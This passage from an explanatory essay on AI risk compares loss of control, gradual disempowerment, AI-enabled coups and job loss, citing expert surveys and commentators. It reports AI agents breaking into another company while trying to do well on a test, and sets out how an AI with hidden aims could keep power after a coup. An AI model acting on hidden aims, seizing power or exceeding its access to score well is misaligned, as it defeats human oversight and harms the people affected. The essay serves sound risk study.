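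The AI systems in the slow half can plan and act in the world, and they are very good at pursuing the wrong target. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, a summary of the debate about the post, rejects in its title the reading that they are simple software that misses the point.

Whether these systems are working as intended depends on whose intention counts. The policing system meets its specification and pleases the mayor while he sees only the statistics, but he would be less pleased if he knew about the burglaries. Davidson considers the most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment similar to Christiano's slow ending, perhaps with somewhat better-aligned AI. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that the same fault can have sudden effects too. If METR's explanation is right, the agents broke into another company because they were trying to do well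 on a test.

### How one danger can lead to another

Competition contributes to all of these dangers. A developer that spends six more months testing a model bears the cost of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of greater safety. Firms that automate in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model have a similar incentive, because each keeps its whole saving on wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales. A government may also hurry to automate its army because a rival is doing so. It then depends on poorly tested AI, and there are fewer people who could refuse unlawful orders.

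The Delphi experts thought practical safeguards would cut the risk from competition by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One of them called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The study can't show whether the experts thought competition was easier to control, since they may have imagined different safeguards.

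Ordinary business decisions could make a takeover easier. Bales argues, in part, that people will already have given AI a great deal of power before any system tries to take more. Companies would do this because AI was cheaper or better than their staff. A system that already managed a bank's payments wouldn't have to break in to control them. Replacing staff would also remove many of the people who might have noticed the system behaving strangely.

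An AI-enabled coup might also lead to AI escaping human control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it with that power and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had hidden aims of its own, it could keep the power. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand power to the plotters, this would be evidence that alignment was working, although that wouldn't help the coup's victims.

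Duvenaud describes a path from job losses to repression. People without jobs would have much more time to protest, and he thinks a state would collapse if 30% or 40% of its population could protest as effectively as protesters do today. Governments would therefore restrict protest, and would have less reason to let people move about freely once nobody had to get to work. Wiblin notes the tension in an argument where people lose their political power because they have become so good at using it. A government could also calm protesters by raising benefits, which might be cheaper than repression in a very rich economy.

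Preventing AI from escaping human control could worsen job loss and the concentration of power. Suppose a laboratory found a way to make any AI system reliably obey its owner. Loss of control would become much less likely, but a bank that had been afraid to let AI handle its accounts could now replace its accountants, and a president who had been afraid to rely on robot soldiers could now do so. Until then, AI's unreliability would have protected some jobs and perhaps some democracies, but keeping AI unreliable on purpose would be reckless.

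Measures against concentrated power have drawbacks too. Publishing the most capable models would prevent a few companies from controlling them, but nobody could recall the copies if a model turned out to be dangerous. Putting all advanced development into one closely guarded project would make it easier to supervise but would also create an ideal target for a coup. AI that refuses unlawful orders, as a safeguard against coups, may also be harder to correct when it is wrong.

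### What should people work on first?

Sudden dangers have a strong claim to priority because people may get no second chance. A developer has to find a model's hidden aims before giving it control of anything important, and a country has to decide who may command its automated forces before it builds them.

Even so, a tenfold difference in probability wouldn't be enough to decide which problem the next researcher should work on. Suppose loss of control had a 10% chance and the loss of all human influence through obedient AI had a 1% chance. Reducing the first by one-hundredth would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk, as would reducing the second by one-tenth. The one-tenth reduction might be easier to achieve if few people had studied the problem, or impossible if nobody knew where to begin. The Delphi study didn't cover which measures would work, so it can't help with this choice.

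Duvenaud thinks research on loss of control is still "massively underinvested in". He thinks the question of how to keep a whole civilisation serving people is even more neglected relative to its importance, but much harder to make progress on. The careers charity 80,000 Hours summarises the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, but is very uncertain how likely gradual disempowerment is and how best to respond to it. It mentions the objection, which Davidson shares, that advanced AI will help people deal with this danger if they avoid the others. A coup or a very unequal economy might deny most people that help.

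The case for preventing mass hardship doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Workers can lose their incomes even if AI stays under human control, and governments already know how to pay benefits. Preventing hardship also takes different people from those who work on keeping AI under control. An economist who designs a capital tax usually wouldn't have worked in computer security instead, although politicians have limited time for both subjects.

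Some precautions would help against both dangers. An inspector who can find a model's hidden aims might also discover that it is secretly loyal to its developer. Human officers who have to approve the use of force can refuse a president's unlawful order or question a machine's strange recommendation. Keeping those officers costs money and may slow an army down, so rival governments would probably have to agree to keep theirs too.
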